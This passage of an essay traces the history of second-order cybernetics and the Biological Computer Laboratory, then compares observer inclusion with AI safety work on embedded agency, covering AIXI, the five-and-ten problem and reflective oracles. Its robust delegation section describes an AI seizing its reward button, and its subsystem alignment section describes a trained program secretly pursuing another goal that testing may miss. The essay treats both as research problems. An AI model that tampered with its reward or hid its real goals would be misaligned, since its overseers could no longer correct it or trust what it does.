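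Krippendorff wants the participants in a conversation to be equals, and he credits family therapists with talking to their clients that way. Equality is hard to achieve in a violent marriage. A frightened woman may not dare to question her husband while he sits next to her, so the therapist may have to see her alone. Babies cannot ask for explanations, and neither can tenants who will move into the flats in twenty years, so other people have to ask on their behalf. What the therapist writes and does also affects the violent husband. She owes him her reasons for calling the police, but she does not need his agreement to call them.

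## Whether second-order cybernetics abandoned engineering, and why AI research ignored it

Family therapists took up von Foerster's ideas more readily than engineers did, although he was a professor of electrical engineering whose laboratory spent its first decade building electronic machines. In their encyclopedia article *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) partly blamed the movement itself. They wrote that its emphasis on the subjectivity of models had led many people to "abandon formal approaches and mathematical modelling altogether" in favor of philosophical or literary discussion. They also reported a fear that it had fostered a "potentially dangerous detachment from concrete phenomena".

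Heylighen and Joslyn, sympathetic critics of second-order cybernetics, welcomed its attention to observers. They found it ironic that one of the most elegant simulations of reflexivity, in which a model affects the thing it models, came from an economist, Brian Arthur. In his 1994 bar problem, which is of this kind, a hundred people each decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than sixty turn up. If everyone believed a forecast of forty, all hundred would go, and if everyone believed a forecast of ninety, nobody would. In Arthur's short, formal program, each person keeps several private forecasting rules and follows whichever has worked best lately. Attendance soon fluctuates around sixty.

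### A machine that counted objects

The charge that second-order cybernetics abandoned engineering does not fit the early years of the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL). The lab's best-known machine was the Numarete, which the graduate student Paul Weston designed. Von Foerster took one to a lecture and introduced it as the simple "eye" of a future automaton.

Asaro, in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, explains how it worked. People laid opaque objects on a square of 144 photocells, twelve by twelve, and a display showed how many objects there were. The circuits found edges in the same way as the network that von Foerster later used to argue for constructivism, so a lit cell counted only if it was next to a shaded one. Suppose one row, with 1 for a lit cell and 0 for a shaded one, reads

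1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1.

Four of the lit cells are next to a shaded one, so the row has four edges and two objects cross it.

A second layer of circuits combined the rows. A coin adds two edges to the count in the row where it begins, and they disappear after the row where it ends, for a total change of four. In one published demonstration the changes totaled sixteen, so there were four objects.

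This sum works for coins but not for every shape. A horseshoe with its ends pointing up has four edges in each upper row and two in each lower row. The changes in the number of edges from row to row add up to eight, so the sum gives two horseshoes instead of one. Asaro writes that the Numarete gave the right answer for objects with holes, and even for objects lying inside holes. If so, the feedback circuits attached to the photocells did more than this arithmetic.

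The Numarete, which the University of Illinois describes as a parallel computer, was only partly parallel. To save money, its builders made it switch on its rows one after another, with twelve calculations running at once in each row. It still finished a count in a fifth of a second. It cost $1,200 to build in 1961, and someone had to reset it before every count, so it could not follow moving objects.

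To count separate objects, a machine has to determine which shaded cells belong together. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers were also interested in this problem. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple neural network whose units each see only a limited part of a picture cannot, in general, determine whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof did not cover networks with feedback, which the Numarete had. The BCL often called the Numarete a "toy" in its presentations, but it addressed a serious problem, and von Foerster had been showing it to people since about 1960.

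### An automaton, an ear and a typing tutor

Critics could make a stronger case against the Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton, which Murray Babcock built for his doctorate in 1960. Some of its modules imitated nerve cells, and the connections between them passed signals more easily the more they were used. When activity fell too low, another module supplied random signals. Asaro concedes that the automaton measured nothing and performed no needed task. He defends it as a way to observe self-organisation, since Babcock had specified how the parts behaved but not what the whole would do. This is a fair defence of an experiment, but with no specified behaviour for the whole, it is hard to say what would have counted as failure.

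The Dynamic Signal Analyzer passed a sound through many filters at once, imitating the way the inner ear was thought to separate frequencies, and showed the results on three oscilloscopes. The US Air Force paid for it and took it to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Weston told Asaro in 2004 that he did not know what experiments anyone had done with it there.

In 1956, Gordon Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood built a machine in Britain to train card-punch operators, who recorded figures as holes in cards for computers to read. The Self-Adaptive Keyboard Instructor (SAKI) showed the trainee a character, lit a lamp to indicate the right key, and timed her separately on each key. As she got faster at a key, SAKI allowed her less time and dimmed the lamp. If she slipped back, it did the reverse.

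Suppose, as a simplification, that every key starts with an allowance of four seconds, and the machine sets each new allowance halfway between the last one and her latest response time for that key. If she finds the 3 in two seconds, its next allowance drops to three seconds. If she takes five seconds to find the 8, its next allowance rises to four and a half.

SAKI recorded what the trainee found hard and used that record to change how she practised, which in turn changed what she found hard. The machine's description of the trainee therefore affected her, and her employer could measure the result with a stopwatch. But the circuit did not include the employer's decision that fast punching was worth having, just as the thermostat's diagram did not include the landlord.

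These machines all predate 1974, when von Foerster named second-order cybernetics. They show that its founders could build things, as Heylighen and Joslyn themselves say, but not that the movement kept building them. Pask did continue, and was still developing teaching systems in the 1980s. The charge of abandoning engineering fits von Foerster's own group better. The historian Albert Müller, in *A Brief History of the BCL*, estimates that more of the group's early publications than its later ones had an immediate practical use. Asaro says that after the laboratory closed, von Foerster gave up its machines for "the abstract theorization of observing systems".

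### The database that was never built

The BCL had practical plans in its last years. In 1970 and 1971 von Foerster proposed research on "direct access intelligence systems". He thought that individuals knew too little of their society's collective knowledge, and he wanted to put terminals in everyday places so that they could ask questions in ordinary language. The planned system, SOLON, would reply with an answer or a question that led towards one, and it would add the user's question to the database. A tenant who asked how to get her boiler repaired might first have to say who owned the flat. If enough tenants asked, their questions would show that something was wrong with the boilers.

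Weston had meanwhile moved from perception machines to the relationship between communication technology and society, according to *Technological Innovations*, a history of the laboratory's inventions. In 1972 he wrote his own proposal for how such a system should structure its data. He and von Foerster presented their subject to a wider scientific audience in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines that Understand* (1973). It appeared in the *Annual Review of Physical Chemistry*, where few AI researchers are likely to have looked.

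Von Foerster criticised AI research in *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition* (1970). He observed that nobody talks about a "proud" IBM computer or a "sly" PDP-8, yet people say that computers have memories, solve problems and prove theorems. He thought they were romanticising the machines.

Heinz von Foerster had a good case about memory. A pocket calculator gives 408 for 17 × 24 without having stored 408 anywhere, so it would be a mistake to search its circuits for the stored answer. A psychologist who searches a brain for a stored telephone number may be making a similar mistake. The case is weaker for proving theorems, because a valid proof remains valid whatever we think about the inner life of the program that printed it. Pask, speaking as an engineer, agreed that questions of consciousness are often irrelevant to making artefacts. Anyone who wanted to build machines that understand therefore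 had to explain what such a machine could do that other machines couldn't.

SOLON would have been one way to find out, but the BCL could not get funding for it. Müller found anonymous reviews of the late proposals in von Foerster's papers. A physiologist doubted that the proposed machines could cope with the known range of human perception, a computing expert wanted a different programming language, and a reviewer who was probably a social scientist doubted the benefit to society. Another found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Müller thinks this reviewer had close ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), because the reviewer seemed familiar with projects by Papert and Terry Winograd.

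Winograd had recently written a working program that followed typed English instructions, though only about toy blocks on a simulated table. The BCL was seeking funding to answer questions about a whole society but had no working system for even a small part of it. Nearly thirty years later, von Foerster still rated the project's chances as "extremely good". Asking computers questions in ordinary language did eventually become common, but through statistical learning from enormous amounts of text rather than the method the laboratory had planned.

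### The Mansfield Amendment and the list of grants

The best-known explanation for the BCL's disappearance is the Mansfield Amendment, passed in late 1969 during the Vietnam War, which required research paid for by the US military to have a direct military use. Umpleby (2008), a former BCL student, reports in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* that the amendment cut off the laboratory's funds, and Müller agrees that it led to the closure. The laboratory was vulnerable because the Air Force, the Navy and the Army supplied seventeen of the twenty-five grants and contracts in a list Müller reprints.

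The dates in the list complicate the explanation, however. Seven grants were running in the spring of 1968. Six of these had ended by September 1969, before the law was passed, and only two new ones began that October. Officials may have expected the law, and the list doesn't give the amounts, so two large grants might have replaced six small ones. But the Air Force also began a new grant in October 1970, almost a year after the amendment, that ran for two years. The list then has a gap until September 1973, when the POINT Foundation in San Francisco began paying for the book *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*.

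The Navy had withdrawn years before the amendment. Asaro says it cancelled its support unexpectedly at the end of 1963, while the list gives July 1961 as the end of the contract. Asaro also says the cancellation ended plans for a Numarete with up to 160,000 photocells.

The amendment applied only to military funding. The National Science Foundation and the Public Health Service had both supported the laboratory in the early 1960s, and the law still allowed civilian agencies to do so. Von Foerster looked for replacement funding and was turned down, so the laboratory's loss of support also depended on the reviewers' decisions. He applied to retire in June 1974, and the laboratory closed two years later.

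Money explains the closure better than it explains why AI researchers ignored the work. The leading AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford also depended heavily on military money, and they survived. By 1969 they had already been pursuing their own line of research for years.

### Dartmouth and the name

Umpleby dates the separation to a meeting at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, where AI got its name. He writes that people who studied the brain valued work that explained cognition, while engineers valued work that led to useful machines, and that the two groups had little contact from then on. Glanville repeats this in *A Cybernetic Musing All the 8s* and suggests that the split may have made the BCL necessary, but he cites an earlier article by Umpleby, so his account is not independent evidence.

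AI research and cybernetics separated gradually. According to Asaro, the first conference on self-organising systems, held in 1959, brought together Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had all been at Dartmouth, with McCulloch, Pask and von Foerster. He dates the firm separation to the end of the 1960s and attributes it partly to struggles over funding and partly to the way new disciplines define their boundaries.

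The founders of AI did want some distance from cybernetics from the start. McCarthy, who chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the Dartmouth meeting, wrote that one reason was to escape association with cybernetics. He considered its concentration on analogue feedback misguided, and he didn't want to have to either accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him. McCarthy's account is first-hand, but he gave it about thirty years later.

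McCarthy's reasons for avoiding the term "cybernetics" concerned feedback circuits and Norbert Wiener. They couldn't have included an objection to second-order cybernetics, which got its name eighteen years after the Dartmouth workshop. By the time von Foerster's circle began writing about observers, AI researchers had already dropped the term "cybernetics".

There was also an intellectual disagreement. Humberto Maturana worked at MIT around 1959 and, according to Müller, had a difficult relationship with Minsky's laboratory. He later complained that AI researchers imitated biological phenomena without distinguishing a phenomenon from its description, and so imitated the description. A chess program that compares possible moves may resemble a commentator's explanation of a game more than anything in the player's head. This is a good objection to using the program as a theory of chess players,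 but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the program to win.

### Results that other people could check

AI researchers could also report scores for their programs. In 1956 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that later proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Anyone could check the proofs and try to write a program that proved more of the theorems.

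Asaro thinks digital simulation did the most to displace the BCL's kind of work. A laboratory could copy a program onto tape and run it on a similar computer with little change. But to extend work on the Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton, it would first have had to spend months building one, and two hand-built copies might have behaved differently. This explains well why people stopped building analogue machines, but not why von Foerster's group never moved its work decisively onto digital ones, even though its department at Illinois also ran the Digital Computer Laboratory, which had built the pioneering computer ILLIAC.

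The BCL was capable of producing checkable results. The Numarete either gave the right number or it didn't. In 1960 von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a formula to past figures for the world's population, N,

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99,

on which the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. Müller says that it outperformed traditional demography into the 1980s. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, when there were about 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The formula failed in the end, but anyone with a census could see when and by how much.

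Checking whether somebody has included the observer is much harder than checking whether a program has proved a theorem. A student who wanted to improve on the Logic Theorist knew what to try, but one who wanted to improve on von Foerster's account of observing systems first had to decide what would count as an improvement. AI later had its own trouble with scores that measured the wrong thing, but even a flawed score lets researchers who have never met compete and build on one another's work.

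### A laboratory built around one man

First-hand recollections of the BCL tend to focus on von Foerster. Weston, who first met him in a seminar on cybernetics, recalls in *Technological Innovations* that he "had never seen a man who could deliver a message like that". Krippendorff describes in *Recollections of Heinz von Foerster, a Rhetorical Genius* (2003) how von Foerster greeted him, a total stranger, like an old friend and suggested that he come to Illinois to study with Ashby. That short encounter set the direction of Krippendorff's intellectual life.

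Maturana told Müller that he could not remember anything one would call a meeting of the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL). Von Foerster talked to each group and understood them all, but the groups did not always understand one another. Müller's analysis of who cited whom confirms this pattern. When von Foerster left, the groups had less to hold them together.

Relations with the university had also deteriorated. In the late 1960s students in a BCL course on heuristics produced *The Whole University Catalogue*, which listed people's interests, including politics, "dope", "LSD" and "sex". Parents' groups protested, and von Foerster had to justify himself at a hearing. An interviewer reported in 1995 that nobody at Illinois remembered the laboratory ten years after it closed.

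Umpleby found the same weakness across the country. American universities set up a few cybernetics programmes, which usually ended when their founders retired or died. The American Society for Cybernetics (ASC) lost control of its journal in a dispute with the publisher and held no meetings in the late 1970s. Even after it recovered, it usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to focus almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about a hundred, evidently because members interested in other kinds of cybernetics saw little reason to stay. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, his history of British cybernetics, Pickering likewise stresses that much of the work took place outside universities, which left the field with few ways to train successors.

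Heylighen and Joslyn compare cybernetics with general systems theory, which is about as weak even though it did not define itself by a turn to the observer. They conclude that the "apparent overreaching" of second-order cybernetics was at most a secondary cause of the weakness of cybernetics. They think the main cause was that computer science, control engineering and AI drew people, money and enthusiasm away from the broad subject that had helped to start them. Weak institutions made this worse. A department of cybernetics with its own degrees might have kept some of the students who left for computer science.

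Constructivist language, such as the claim that the environment is our invention, probably kept some engineers away too, but the evidence for this is thin. The reviewers Müller quotes objected to the feasibility, software and usefulness of the proposals, and none of them mentions constructivism in the quoted remarks. By the time this language had become prominent in the 1970s, AI researchers had their own journals and conferences and seldom came across it, so they did not need to reject it.

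### Where the ideas went

Soon after he retired to California, von Foerster was lecturing regularly at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, where family therapists took up the ideas his peers had not accepted. According to Müller, management and organisational consultants followed, and in the 1980s the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made the observer and self-reference central to his theory of society.

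Stafford Beer's work in management was more practical. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official in Salvador Allende's government, invited him to Chile to help run its nationalised industries. Beer's team linked factories by telex and wrote software to detect unusual changes in their production figures. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Flores went into exile and later wrote a 1986 critique of AI with Winograd, whose blocks program had impressed AI researchers. The critique introduced Maturana's ideas to many designers of computer systems.

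Designers had a reason to be interested, because a product that passes its technical tests can still fail with its users. Krippendorff had come to Illinois from the Ulm School of Design in West Germany, and he later argued that designers need "second-order understanding", meaning an understanding of how other people understand things. For example, the designer of a ticket machine knows that the green button confirms a purchase, but she also needs to know that a hurried passenger may think it means "start". She can find this out by watching passengers, and if moving the button stops the wrong purchases, the idea has proved useful.

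Second-order cyberneticians were also early users of computer networks. For three years in the late 1970s, Umpleby ran an online discussion of general systems theory for researchers across the United States and a few in Europe. Their modems at first ran at 300 baud, or about thirty characters a second, so a ten-page paper of 20,000 characters took eleven minutes to arrive. The National Science Foundation paid the telephone charges. When the grant ran out, the universities would not pay them, and most academics could not afford regular email for almost fifteen years.

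### The revival

Cybernetics regained an academic institution in 2021, when the Australian National University opened a School of Cybernetics under Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had worked for many years at the chip maker Intel. The school teaches the subject to master's students. In the United States, Pangaro started #NewMacy, a series of meetings named after the Macy conferences. The series treats present-day AI as one of the problems that need discussion across disciplines.

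A school can outlive its founder, which the BCL could not, and meetings can introduce people who would otherwise never talk. But neither gives people a method for working differently and finding out whether it helped. The recent computing papers on meta-control have methods, but these leave out the people who set the goals.

Some of the most useful work on observers comes from researchers who don't call it second-order cybernetics. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were grading the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, because they noticed kinds of error they had not thought of. This "criteria drift", as Shankar and colleagues called it, is the sort of loop between observer and observed that von Foerster wanted people to look for.

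It also suggests a simple procedure. Suppose an evaluator passes fourteen of twenty chatbot answers on Monday. On Friday, after grading several hundred others, she regrades the same twenty without seeing her earlier marks and passes nine. The answers have not changed, so the difference comes from her. She can then decide whether her standards have improved or she is just tired, and regrade the week's other answers if necessary. Cyberneticians could develop and test such procedures, for example by checking whether teams that use them catch more faults before a system is released. So far the revival's clearest achievements are in teaching and in bringing people together.

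## Observer inclusion and embedded agency compared

AI safety researchers call their version of the problem of an observer inside the system embedded agency. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world that it reasons about and acts on, as a robot vacuum cleaner is part of the flat. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. The contrast is much the same as in Bateson's diagram of the engineer and Wiener.

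### An agent outside its world

The model for Alexei is AIXI, a formula for an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats each possible environment as a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It starts with all such programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. As it acts, it discards every program whose output differs from what it has observed. For each action, it averages the future reward over the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing well, and takes the action with the highest average.

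Suppose AIXI has one last choice between two levers, and only two programs still match its observations. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 3. The programs' weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left lever.

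No computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, since an ideal can explain something without being practical. They object that AIXI stands outside its environment, exchanging only actions, observations and rewards with it. AIXI is larger than any environment it considers, and because it considers only environments that a computer could run, none of them contains AIXI. Its position is much like that of Ashby's experimenter after Ashby had reduced the flying-saucer protocol to pairs of letters. If a lever cuts the agent's power cable, the formula can represent the rewards stopping, but not the calculation stopping.

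Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Emmy, by contrast, has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can think about and change herself, and is made of the same material as everything around her.

### Four problems

These features cause problems that Demski and Garrabrant sort into four overlapping kinds. One is decision theory, which is about how an embedded agent can choose. AIXI can evaluate what each lever would do because its environment is a function that accepts either action. Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is another fact about her world. If she can predict which one she will take, it is hard to say what it means to ask what the other would have led to.

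The problem of embedded world-models is that an agent has to represent a world larger than itself. A robot with 16 gigabytes of memory would need all 16 to hold an exact copy of that memory, which would leave no room for a model of its surroundings. A rough model can also fail because other people can see it and respond to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road still under construction while the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road differently, so that no map can be accurate, however large it is.

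Robust delegation concerns handing a task to something more capable than oneself. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like. Seizing the button would earn it more reward than learning what they want. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that scores each plan by its current estimate of what is valuable, not by how often it expects the button to be pressed. A plan to seize the button then scores badly, because a pressed button has no value in itself. Someone still has to specify what is valuable, or a reliable way of learning it.

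Subsystem alignment is about an agent's own parts. A training procedure searches many possible programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds may pursue something else, as the maze-running mouse sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese. Testing may not reveal this. Suppose engineers want a program that prints only 1, and they can't read its code. It might print 1 a million times and then print 0. Among programs of a given length that eventually print 0, the longest wait before the first 0 grows with length faster than any computable function, so no general algorithm can tell the engineers how long to watch.

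### Taking five dollars instead of ten

The best-known example of the decision problem offers an agent a choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. The agent wants only money and receives the value of the note it takes. It has its own source code and that of the universe. For a long but limited time, it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y." It takes the five if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

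One might expect it to find no such proof and take the ten. However, in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "If Paris is in Spain, I get nothing" is true. Let S be the sentence "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0." The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. A long enough search will find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
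3. The universe will then pay 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent will not have taken the ten, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
7. So S is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that arithmetic can prove "if a given sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it can already prove. As an article in Inference explains, this is surprising because anything provable is true if the axioms of arithmetic are sound, so one would expect arithmetic to be able to prove the implication for every sentence. Steps 1 to 5 seem only to comment on a proof that might not exist, but together with the theorem they produce that proof.

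The agent has not broken any rule of logic. S is true, but only because the agent never takes the ten. It will not learn otherwise by thinking longer or repeating the choice, since it always takes the five and gets the 5 it expected.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in this example. Their program takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. If these were reversed, the same argument would lead it to take the ten. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, questions whether the result is interesting in a version whose agent stops only when it proves one particular sentence. The objection is fair because such an agent is no longer looking for the most money.

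The problem can arise even without the rigging. An agent that tries short proofs first, and takes whichever note the first suitable proof favours, quickly finds the honest proof in the simple universe and takes the ten. But if someone rewrites the universe's program in a more complicated but equivalent form, the honest proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly changes, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

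Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the ten cannot calculate the probability of a result given that it does, because the calculation divides zero by zero. An earlier post by Garrabrant, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes the problem in a system that sets probabilities through a market of imaginary traders. One trader bets that the action the agent is about to reject would turn out badly, but the bet counts only if the agent takes that action. The agent relies on the market's probabilities and rejects the action, so the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet in the next round.

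If the agent took the other action occasionally, say one time in a hundred at random, the trader would sometimes lose, but the agent could still learn the wrong lesson. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. If he steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may not foresee it and he may profit. If stealing were his normal policy, she would see that and not hire him. The results of his occasional thefts are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if he stole regularly.

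### Reflective oracles

A different difficulty arises when agents try to predict one another. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they don't. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running the other's code, neither finishes, because each is running a program that is running it. Game theorists avoid this by listing the players separately from the rest of the world and letting them choose at random.

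Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted players to be as ordinary a part of the world as "rocks or clouds". They gave the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no normal program can. One such question is "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than ½?", where the program may itself use the same oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is above ½ and no if it is below ½, but it may be random if the probability is exactly ½.

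This freedom lets the oracle handle the liar paradox. A program might ask the oracle whether it will output 1 and then do the opposite. If the oracle always says yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle says yes with probability ½, the fixed point of 1 − x, the program outputs 1 half the time and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that answers all such questions consistently, and that agents using it play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time.

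The repair does not solve the five-and-ten problem, because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent already has a separate program that gives the consequences of each action, including those it won't take. Emmy finds it hard to work out those consequences in the first place.

All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Suppose two friends have to meet at either the station or the café. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the café. Each equilibrium corresponds to a different reflective oracle, so friends with different oracles could end up in different places. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. It describes as somewhat encouraging the fact that certain reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that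 a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's behaviour. But the program can't generally tell when its guesses have settled.

### Universal agents that include themselves

Hutter himself has helped extend AIXI to embedded agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's environments with "universes", programs that produce the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it also doesn't know exactly what program it is running. It learns about both from its actions and observations.

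An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, predicted its own actions but kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it had a self-model without being part of the world it modelled. Cole Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI", also from 2025, predicts actions and observations together, but the hypotheses it can consider don't include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles, and an alternative of their own, to construct a set of universes broad enough to include some that contain their agents.

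Because such an agent treats its own action as evidence, it can reach different decisions from a dualistic agent. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the standard analysis has both defect. Now suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the other player, which runs similar code, will make the same move as it does. It expects to earn 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it needs to be at least about 71 per cent sure for cooperating to be the better choice. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to choose an action for what it reveals as well as for what it causes. Meulemans and colleagues think this is rational for an agent that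 is part of the world it is predicting.

They also show that the agent has a general reason to expect others to resemble it. A universe where two agents run the same 1,000-bit program has a shorter description than one where they run two unrelated programs of that length, so a rule that favours short descriptions gives the first universe more weight. This case has practical relevance because many AI systems share the same underlying model.

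These agents avoid dividing by zero because they never completely rule out any action. Demski and Garrabrant had warned that a little uncertainty is not enough. An agent that always turns left may expect to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which gives it a bad reason for never turning right. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result. For any fixed way of behaving, there are starting beliefs that make it look best to the agent, because the agent takes any departure from that behavior as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The agent then never tries anything else, so it never finds out whether it was right. An agent with the wrong starting beliefs could go on taking the five-dollar note.

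The new agents are only partly embedded. They and their universes are now the same kind of program, but no real computer can run that kind, so the agents are hardly the small, limited reasoners that Emmy stands for. Their histories still alternate between actions and observations, which gives them the fixed channels that Emmy lacks. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can't be computed and must share an oracle, and they leave open how such an agent could safely change its own goals.

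### Who is inside

Researchers in embedded agency and second-order cybernetics agree that nobody reasons about the world from outside it. Demski and Garrabrant write that embedded agents "don't have the luxury of stepping outside of the universe". Von Foerster made the same point by contrasting onlookers with participants. Researchers in both fields also encountered self-reference as soon as they included the reasoner in the world.

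Von Foerster placed the scientist inside the observed system, while Demski and Garrabrant place a machine there. They want the machine to be able to account for itself, but they describe it from outside. Whoever sets the five-and-ten problem writes one program for the agent and another for the universe, and decides where one ends and the other begins.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that to try out different agents in a problem, a researcher must already have divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which they call most of the work. But they use this observation to explain what Emmy finds difficult, not to examine their own choices. They likewise describe evolution as maximising reproductive fitness. In a footnote they add that one could see it as optimising many things or nothing, but that "this doesn't matter", passing over the observer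 much as Ashby had.

Of the five meanings of including the observer, embedded agency mainly studies disturbance and self-application in the machine, so in von Foerster's terms it is still first-order work. This doesn't undermine the theorems, but it matters more in robust delegation, where people appear chiefly as the source of goals that a machine should respect. Demski and Garrabrant say that the challenge is partly to put the original, less capable agent in the feedback loop "in the right way", but they say less about how researchers' choice of model affects which ways of doing this they consider.

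### Whether the agent is wrong

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent that takes five dollars chooses badly because it would have received ten by choosing otherwise. The universe's program is fixed, regardless of what the agent can prove. They consider the reply that such "what if" claims are "subjective, invented by the agent", but answer that this doesn't resolve the mystery, because intelligent agents do something in the real world when they make decisions.

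A strict constructivist would find it harder to say what is wrong. The belief that taking ten dollars brings nothing is viable in von Glasersfeld's sense, because it survives every time the agent acts on it and the agent gets the payment it predicted. A constructivist could reply that an agent that takes the ten serves the same goal better, so its beliefs are more viable. That is true, but somebody has to compare the two agents. The agent that always takes the five cannot do this and has no outside help, whereas the landlord with the leaking boiler had a tenant who could install an alarm.

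Second-order cybernetics requires only modest constructivism, which avoids this problem because it allows the agent's belief about the ten-dollar note to be wrong.

### A puzzle to solve or a condition to accept

Von Foerster treated being part of the universe as a choice, whereas Demski and Garrabrant treat it as a fact about Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, and ask how she can reason well in spite of it. They present this as an intellectual puzzle. They are concerned that people may build powerful systems while using confused concepts of what an agent is, but they don't expect future machines to have trouble choosing between a $5 and a $10 bill.

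Researchers in the two fields therefore judge success differently. A theory of embedded agency succeeds if someone can specify an agent and prove that it chooses well, and anyone can check whether the agent takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem. The field has made only partial progress by this standard, but researchers can say where each attempt fails. Second-order cyberneticians look for changes in how people observe, talk and take responsibility, which are worth having but harder to check.

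Both fields appeal to Occam's razor, but they use it differently. Glanville argued that second-order cybernetics satisfies the razor better than first-order cybernetics because it explains more with less, though he did not say how to measure either. Meulemans and colleagues measure simplicity in bits and derive a narrower result about the resemblance between agents.

### Two literatures that rarely meet

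Demski and Garrabrant cite Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* but no cybernetician. Meulemans and colleagues, when discussing consciousness, cite Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, which comes from first-order cybernetics. They also cite J. Foerster, who works on agents that take one another's learning into account and is not the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster. A web search pairing the two fields turns up no second-order cybernetician who cites work on embedded agency, though one search is weak evidence that none does.

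If neither field borrowed from the other, their agreement is some evidence that the problem is real and not a product of one school's vocabulary. The evidence is not strong, because both fields drew on the same logic of paradox and self-reference, including Gödel's work.

Embedded agency has no account of the person who sets the problem. In the five-and-ten problem, ten dollars is better than five because the programmer defined it that way. If the ten-dollar note were in a waiter's tip jar, an agent that reliably took it would still satisfy the theorem, even though it would be stealing from the waiter. Second-order cybernetics at least gives the researcher a reason to ask who put the notes there and who else has a claim on them.

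Second-order cybernetics has no examples this precise of how reasoning from inside a system goes wrong. Von Foerster treated stability as the mark of an object, and Kauffman's eigenforms are stable, but so is the belief that ten dollars brings nothing. The same can happen in an organisation. Suppose the members of a learned society never invite students because they are sure students would find the meetings dull. No student comes, so the members see nothing that contradicts their belief.

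The remedy from the five-and-ten problem would be to invite students to one in ten meetings, chosen at random, and see who comes back. The security guard example suggests that this remedy has a limit, because students who enjoy an occasional visit might not want to join a society that expects them every month. The members could find that out only by changing their normal policy for a while.

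## When an objective changes the people it serves

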